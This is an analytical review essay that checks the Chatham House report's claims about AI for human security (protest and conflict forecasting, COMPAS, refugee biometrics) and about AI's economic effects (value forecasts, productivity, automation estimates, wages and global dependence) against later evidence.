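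Roff considered the objection that a flawed word list doesn't matter if the forecasts come true. She answered that MITRE's hand-made list of protests covered only the original project. The developers proposed an automated replacement, but software that reads the news can count one protest twice or misunderstand a report. A good score in Latin America is therefore weak evidence of how EMBERS performed elsewhere. I think this criticism is stronger than the one about the word list, because it applies to any forecasting system used in a new region without people to check it.

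Roff still saw "great utility" in such systems if their makers were open about the limits, but she noted that EMBERS had run only as a research activity. Goodman (2015) had reported in *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* that over a dozen US agencies received updates on the research, but that agencies were not acting on the forecasts in a concerted way. Knowing about a threat was only the first of Roff's three constraints. Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025) describes later extensions to mass migration and cyberattacks, and quotes a developer as saying that numerous companies now sell related services.

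### Forecasting wars

VIEWS, the best-known public system for forecasting armed conflict, predicts deaths month by month, up to three years ahead. Its team also ran a competition to forecast deaths and the uncertainty around them (Hegre et al., 2025). According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), 13 teams entered 23 models and submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. Forecasting in advance is a much better test of a model than fitting it to wars whose outcome is already known.

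The entries also show how hard early warning is in practice. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes an entry whose latest data were three months old when the forecast period started, so they could not reflect a war that broke out in between. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tests another model on nearly the same year. In that test year, 77 countries had at least one conflict death, and Ukraine had the most deaths, 57,166. A forecaster could have got much of this right by assuming that existing wars would continue.

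Past violence is a very good guide to future violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested a model called HydraNet, which uses the location and timing of past conflict and no political or economic data. It beat the 2020 version of VIEWS, which uses many more kinds of data, on the main measure for all three types of violence studied. Both models also clearly beat a forecast of no change, except on the Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened), where the cautious no-change forecast remained competitive. Good scores of this kind are evidence that a model can help decide where to send aid during a war, but weaker evidence that it can foresee a new one.

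### Would better forecasts open a power gap?

Since 2018, algorithms have caught up with some of the best human forecasters on general forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the systems were being compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute listed the same caveat.

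A second test avoids the problem by using current human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared 10 professional forecasters with a team of the 10 best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by 20.03 points. Four of the 10 professionals still beat every individual bot. Neither test is mainly about war, so AI systems that match humans on average may still be weaker on the questions that matter most for human security.

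The report warns of a power gap between states, which depends on predictive systems being both accurate and trusted. These systems are now close to accurate enough for ordinary questions, but the technology is spreading quickly. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasters. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A small foreign ministry can now get a forecast nearly as good as a rich one's, which suggests a narrower gap.

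A gap could still come from secret data, from the ability to act on a warning, or from conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges. These forecasts estimate how one event would change the chances of another, and a government choosing between sanctions and talks needs such estimates. A state that privately worked out how to make them reliably might gain a real advantage.

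### Planning a peacekeeping mission

Roff's boldest projection about planning concerned the UN's Department of Field Support, which supplied peacekeeping missions. She saw "no ostensible reason" why planning software could not meet the department's main objectives and automate most of its tasks. Her evidence was research on emergency logistics rather than trials inside the UN. That research covered algorithms that choose sites for supplies, plan routes and estimate how much relief people need.

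Roff's explanation for the UN's delays also weakens her argument. The UN took six to 12 months to field a credible mission, which she blamed on the rigid process for setting one up and a shortage of money. Software cannot pass a Security Council resolution or persuade a government to send troops. It could save time on supplies, but it might save the most time on planning. Roff noted in a footnote that the UN started planning only after the political decisions, although much of the information about an ongoing conflict was available earlier. Software could keep draft plans up to date for a dozen possible missions, but people could do that too, so the obstacle is at least partly a rule about when planning starts.

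Forecasting does not solve the timing problem either. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares a new conflict model with VIEWS, uses a six-month horizon because forecasts of this kind are probably not reliable 12 months ahead. Six months' warning would be barely enough for the UN's fastest deployment. The UN replaced the Department of Field Support in 2019 as part of an administrative reorganisation, not because software had taken over its work.

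### Sentencing scores and refugees' fingerprints

Roff warned that AI could also disempower people. Her example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

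Both could be right. In another invented example, 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In group A it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would not have reoffended. In group B it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of those who would not have reoffended. Researchers including Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg proved that an imperfect tool cannot in general equalise all these measures when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Roff's statement that COMPAS scored black defendants incorrectly "along all metrics" overlooks this conflict. Her worry about unfairness still stands, but more diverse data would not remove the need to choose which errors matter most.

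Roff's warning about refugees has held up better. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was collecting biometric data such as fingerprints to reduce fraud, and Roff feared that governments could use the data for political oppression. She quoted a refugee from Myanmar who had given his fingerprints in Malaysia without knowing what they were for. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had passed data on at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, the country they had fled, to check who could return. UNHCR, which had helped collect the data, said it had explained the purpose and obtained consent, but refugees told Human Rights Watch they had not understood this.

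### Access and outside review

Roff wanted AI for human security to be open source so that its benefits would reach everyone. She cited OpenAI as one attempt at this, but noted that most people lacked the data to build strong systems. OpenAI soon became less open. It published no details of GPT-4's size or training data in 2023, though it released two smaller models for anyone to download in 2025. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released strong models, so access has widened even though OpenAI has not led the effort.

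Open access is not always safe, however. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledged that governments could abuse forecasts of protests, but argued that better information about public anger might help some dictatorships negotiate a transition to democracy. That seems optimistic, since police could use the same forecasts to arrest organisers before a protest.

Roff's example of good oversight did not last. DeepMind Health had appointed unpaid independent reviewers to examine its work and its handling of British patients' data, but a company can also remove a panel it creates. Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the team behind DeepMind's main health app, and the panel was wound up.

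### Paying for humanitarian AI and writing the rules

EMBERS illustrates why the report called for dedicated funding for humanitarian AI. It got its money from an intelligence programme, and Goodman described its goal as helping to protect Americans overseas and US allies. Dedicated funding is now harder to find because the US closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain and Germany also cut aid. New software has to compete with food and medicine for less money.

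Flood warning is one of the better things to spend money on. In 2020 the World Food Programme sent households in Bangladesh about $53 each when forecasts showed a severe flood coming. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than comparable households that received nothing. The forecasts came mainly from conventional flood models, so this is evidence for acting early, not for AI. Better AI forecasts would help only where someone has already arranged the payments.

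Governments have done more about codes of practice. The EU published a voluntary code for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with companies, academics and civil society. This is close to the cooperation between engineers and policymakers that the report recommended. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. California went further that September with a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

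These rules govern the companies that build the most capable models. They would not have protected the Rohingya, whose data passed between a UN agency and two governments without the need for advanced AI. Roff had asked for rules on that kind of data sharing.

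## The economy, argued from forecasts and history

In his chapter of the Chatham House report, Cukier wrote about effects that had barely begun, whereas Roff could point to existing systems. Cukier therefore relied on other people's forecasts for AI's economic value and on history for its effect on workers. He saw a good chance of a productivity boom and leaned towards optimism about jobs, but was more worried about wages and poor countries.

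### The forecasts due by 2025

Cukier collected estimates from Bank of America Merrill Lynch, from the consultancies McKinsey, PwC and Accenture, and from Analysis Group, whose study Facebook funded. He called them "eye-watering" and noted that they varied widely, but took them as a sign that AI would release a huge amount of value.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America (2015) | $14–33 trillion a year in "impact value" from robots and AI | 2025 |
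| McKinsey (2013) | $10–25 trillion a year from robots, AI and data-intensive technologies, including $0.2–1.9 trillion from autonomous vehicles | 2025 |
| Analysis Group (2016) | $1.49–2.95 trillion over ten years | 2026 |
| PwC (2017) | World GDP up to 14% higher because of AI | 2030 |
| Accenture (2016) | US growth of 4.6% a year instead of 2.6% | 2035 |

Actual world output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* series. McKinsey's range would be 8–21% of that, and Bank of America's 12–28%. World output was about $75 trillion in 2015, so Bank of America's range equals a third to three-quarters of the growth since then, not adjusted for inflation.

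That doesn't quite refute either forecast, because "impact value" is not GDP. Business Standard's *The $33-trn tech payoff* explains that McKinsey counted consumer surplus, the benefits people get without paying for them, such as time saved by a quick search. McKinsey Global Institute expected consumers to receive much, and often most, of the value. No statistical office measures this surplus, so the forecasts are very hard to prove wrong. The vehicle forecast is an exception. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gave about 14 million paid rides in 2025. Even at a generous $100 each, those rides would be worth $1.4 billion, against a low estimate of $200 billion for all autonomous vehicles.

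The two biggest forecasts also look like the same forecast. In 2013 McKinsey gave a range of $14–33 trillion for 12 "disruptive" technologies, which included energy, materials and bioscience as well as AI. Bank of America gave the same range for annual "creative disruption impact", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Where Merrill Lynch Sees AI and Robot Stocks Going From Here* (2017). The bank's $1.9 trillion for driverless cars and drones also matches the top of McKinsey's range for vehicles. The bank seems very likely to have borrowed McKinsey's numbers. If so, Cukier presented McKinsey's work twice and credited AI and robots with the value of other technologies, such as new batteries and genetics.

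Analysis Group's total works out at no more than $0.3 trillion a year, less than a thirtieth of McKinsey's lowest figure. PwC's forecast is hard to check because it compares the world with one that has no AI, which nobody can observe. Accenture's is easier to check, and growth is not yet on course to match it. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, which is below the rate Accenture expected without AI.

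### Does GDP hide the gains?

Cukier argued that economic figures could disappoint because GDP counts only what people pay for. If somebody uses Google's free translation service instead of hiring a translator, that person is better off but measured output falls. Measured productivity also falls, both as output per worker and as total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

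The argument works for households but much less well for businesses, which buy a lot of translation. Statisticians calculate a firm's contribution to GDP as its sales minus the cost of what it buys from others. If a firm stops paying a translator and its own sales stay the same, its contribution rises by as much as the translator's falls. Households also spend the money they save on other things. AI is also no longer mostly free, since companies now pay a great deal for it.

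Cukier also misread some of his evidence. He cited David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf as finding that US productivity lagged between 1995 and 2004, as information technology spread. Productivity actually grew quickly in those years and slowed after 2004, and Byrne and colleagues found little evidence that mismeasurement caused the slowdown. This history supports his hope that AI could bring a boom but undermines his claim that the statistics would miss it.

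Recent US productivity growth has been good but not extraordinary. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the 1940s and better than the roughly 1.5% a year of 2007–2019. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% for the latest quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, and notes that the official release gave no causes. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, and they have been buying a lot for data centres.

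Evidence from individual workplaces is more encouraging. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains for inexperienced staff. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of whether AI is a financial bubble, cautions that gains on single tasks do not automatically produce gains across the economy. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed executives in four rich countries. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, although they expected some over the next three.

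A calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) shows why small effects are plausible. He estimated that over ten years AI would profitably do or assist with 4.6% of the economy's work, by value, and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplied together, these figures imply that total factor productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the whole decade. His inputs came from studies of early models and now look low. But even with three times the share of work and twice the saving, the gain would be about 4%, or 0.4% a year, a fifth of the extra growth Accenture forecast for 2035.

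### Forty-seven per cent or nine

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were susceptible to automation over the next few decades. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, working for the OECD, put the average across 21 countries at 9%. Both teams counted jobs with more than a 70% chance of being automatable, but Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while Arntz and her colleagues scored individual workers.

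The two studies count bookkeeping clerks differently. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations a computer could do, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much each one needed skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. Bookkeeping clerks scored 98%, so all of them were included in the 47%. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and only 24% of the clerks worked without either teamwork or face-to-face contact. Under this approach, a clerk who types in invoices all day still gets a high score, but one who also chases clients and advises managers gets a lower score and may not be counted.

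Cukier was right that the task-based approach, which he preferred, is subtler, but its 9% estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Arntz and colleagues built their model on Frey and Osborne's scores, so it carries over their 2013 opinions about what computers can do. Some of a clerk's conversations with colleagues may also happen only because a person keeps the books, and software that kept them would make those conversations unnecessary. The estimate also depends on where the cut-off is set. When the OECD repeated the exercise in 2018, it found 14% of jobs above the 70% line and another 32% between 50% and 70%.

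These numbers are all estimates of what machines could do, not of what employers will do, so none of them is a forecast of unemployment. The IMF's more recent estimate has a similar problem. Its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said in October that AI would affect about 40% of jobs over time, but Kurtenbach quotes her as including jobs that AI improves as well as those it eliminates.

### Why Cukier leaned towards optimism

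Cukier's best historical example was weaving. During the 19th century, machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. With 2% of the labour left, each weaver could make 50 times as much, so jobs could grow only if people bought more than 50 times as much cloth. They did, because cloth became cheap enough for people to buy spare clothes and curtains.

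This can stop working once people have enough of the product. Cukier also mentioned that the number of American bank tellers grew as cash machines spread, but teller jobs have fallen by roughly a third since 2010. He noted that elevator operator was the only occupation in the 1950 US census that automation had eliminated by 2010. This is weaker evidence, because an occupation stays on such a list even if most of its workers lose their jobs.

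He also appealed to tacit knowledge, skills people have but cannot put into words. A programmer cannot write instructions for a skill that nobody can describe. That was a good argument about hand-written software, but machine-learning systems don't need such instructions because they learn from examples, as image-recognition systems already did in 2018. The argument is more persuasive for physical work, where examples are harder to collect.

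Finally, Cukier thought people would still want human contact from nurses, teachers and coaches, even if a machine could do the work. This is probably his most durable point, because it depends on what customers want rather than on what machines can do. But he also assumed that machines could not form a meaningful bond with most people, and many people now confide in chatbots.

### Wages and robots

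Cukier presented wages as the one point optimists and pessimists agreed on. If machines get cheaper, people may have to accept lower pay to keep their jobs. He expected pay to recover eventually, but British workers in the industrial revolution waited about 60 years for substantial gains.

His main modern evidence was a 2017 working paper on industrial robots by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. He wrote that for each extra robot per thousand workers, 6.2 workers lost their jobs and wages fell by 0.7%, with milder effects nationally. A footnote in Cummings and colleagues credits the adjusted figures to a New York Times article. The figures are about right for the places that adopted the robots. In the version of the paper published in 2020, each robot eliminated about 6.6 jobs locally but 3.3 nationally, and one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages nationally by 0.42%. The national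 effect is smaller partly because cheaper goods benefit people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied factory robots between 1990 and 2007, so their results are only a rough guide to the effects of software that does office work.

Cukier reviewed some remedies without choosing between them. One was a universal basic income, which critics said would remove the incentive to work. A Finnish trial has since provided some evidence against that objection. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, and they worked slightly more than the comparison group. The trial did not test how people who already had jobs would respond.

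### The labour record

Cukier's optimism has held up for the workforce as a whole but looks weaker for people starting their careers. In "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. This figure measures the gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if employment fell from 100 to 89 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 110 among the peers.

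The Banque de France's "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (October 2026) reported a similar pattern in France. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In the US, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, as Axios reported in "1m+ missing jobs" (November 2026). They attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

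The cause is hard to establish because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates sharply and technology companies were starting to undo their pandemic hiring. Comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI removes shocks that hit all jobs equally, but software firms are both heavily exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates. The Burning Glass figure is even weaker evidence because it depends on the pre-pandemic trend continuing. A more convincing test would compare otherwise similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

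Two occupations that Cukier discussed have grown, although Frey and Osborne had given paralegals a 94% chance of being automatable and heavy-truck drivers 79%. US government estimates put paralegals at about 326,000 in 2018 and 376,000 in 2024, and heavy-truck drivers at about 1.96 million and 2.24 million. Cukier had pointed out that paralegal jobs kept growing as law firms bought software, and that continued. Truck drivers kept their jobs because driverless trucks were not ready, so their numbers don't show what happens once the technology works. Paralegals are a better test, but the figures end before the strongest current models existed, and government forecasters expect almost no growth in paralegal jobs between 2024 and 2034.

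An earlier paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment in jobs exposed to AI had adjusted more than wages. Cukier had expected people to keep their jobs at lower pay, but so far young people who do not get hired seem to be hurt most.

### The route out of poverty

Poor countries have often grown by exporting cheap goods and then learning to make better ones. Japan took this route in the early 20th century, and Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea followed. Cukier feared that automation would close this route by making low wages less of an advantage. An American car welder cost about $25 an hour and a robot about $8. Boston Consulting Group thought the robot's cost could fall to $2 by 2030, but Cukier thought 80 cents more likely. At either cost, a carmaker would have little reason to move its welding abroad. Cukier based his estimate on an analogy with computers,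 which is optimistic because much of a robot's cost is machinery, installation and maintenance.

The economist Tyler Cowen suggested a less gloomy possibility, that a poor country could import the robots and produce for its own people. It might make cheap televisions, for example, and employ people to make programmes for them. Cukier replied that this kind of growth would be unequal, because it lacks the pressure that export manufacturing puts on governments to build roads and schools that everybody uses. But a country also needs foreign currency to buy robots, and exports are the usual way to earn it.

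Some countries can still grow through exports. Vietnam's goods exports rose from about $244 billion in 2018 to $475 billion in 2025, though American tariffs on China contributed by pushing some production to Vietnam. Studies disagree about how robots in richer countries affect poorer ones. Marius Faber (2020) found that American robots reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that export to the US. Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb (2020) found that Spanish firms bought more from lower-income countries after adopting robots, perhaps because the firms grew and needed more parts.

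Cukier focused on factories, but current AI is better at office work than at welding. Service exports, such as call centre work in the Philippines, are therefore probably more exposed than manufacturing, but he did not discuss them. Many of the customer-support agents in the 2025 study were Filipino, and the AI assistant made newer agents much more productive. That could help poor countries compete, or let foreign clients hire fewer people. The Philippine industry was still adding jobs in 2025.

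### Dependence on two countries

Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, argued in 2017 that other countries would become economic dependents of the US or China, partly because AI would leave them with mass joblessness. Cukier found this "overly cynical". He argued that if countries adopted AI at roughly the same pace, as they did with mobile phones, the balance between them would not change much.

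Lee was right about which countries would lead. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the US had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China 15%, though their data covered only 10–20% of the world total. According to Kurtenbach, the IMF says the two countries account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. The strongest public models of late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the American ones.

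The use of AI has spread much further than its production. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the South. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were both above 60%, while the US ranked 24th, at 28%. These figures give some support to Cukier's comparison with phones, although the gap between North and South had widened slightly since the first half of the year.

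But wide use does not refute Lee, because a country where everybody relies on American or Chinese AI is more dependent than one where nobody uses it. Phones are also a poor comparison, because no government rationed them the way the US has rationed AI chips. The US restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have capped sales to most other countries too, then withdrew it in May. That December, Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. A country that plans its economy around AI has to worry about what the US will decide next.

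Lee overstated his case. The joblessness he predicted has not happened, and the United States depends on other countries too, since Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines from the Netherlands. Open-weight models also give other countries a fallback, because nobody can take back a model they have already downloaded, though they still need chips to run it.

The effect on growth is harder to judge. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that growth has become more concentrated, but expensive oil is a cause as well as AI. Cukier expected Africa and Latin America to lag because they were short of data and algorithms. That explanation has not held up well, since good algorithms are now free to download, yet fewer than four in ten Africans used the internet in 2025.

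### Experts at home and a better-informed public

Several governments have tried to depend less on the US and China by building their own AI expertise, as the report recommended. India approved a programme worth about $1.2 billion in 2024, and Swiss public institutions released an open model, Apertus, in 2025. Neither effort has produced a rival to the leading models.

Countries have found it harder to keep experts than to train them. MacroPolo, an American think tank, looked at the top fifth of researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 47% had taken their first degree in China, while American institutions employed 42% of the group. The recommendation also leaves out chips, which a country's engineers need to train a large model. Most governments would probably get more independence from having people who can test and adapt open-weight models than from trying to build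 a leading model.

Public understanding of AI has seen more activity than measurable progress. A free Finnish course, *Elements of AI*, opened a month before the report came out and has enrolled more than a million people. Since February 2025, EU law has required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, although the European Commission proposed softening this duty in November 2025. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in December 2022 to identify AI in six everyday uses, 30% got all six right. Far more people have used AI since then, but using a chatbot does not teach people when to distrust it. The report also urged teaching people what AI is not, which is risky because the answer changes so quickly that a course based on the report's own account of AI would already be out of date.

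The report also recommended that schools and universities produce more AI engineers and more workers with the emotional skills that machines might lack. Cukier doubted that more science and technology teaching would protect jobs, because AI was advancing fastest in those subjects. He saw a case for teaching social and caring skills instead. AI's progress in coding and mathematics since then has strengthened that case, though people still need enough technical knowledge to check AI's work.
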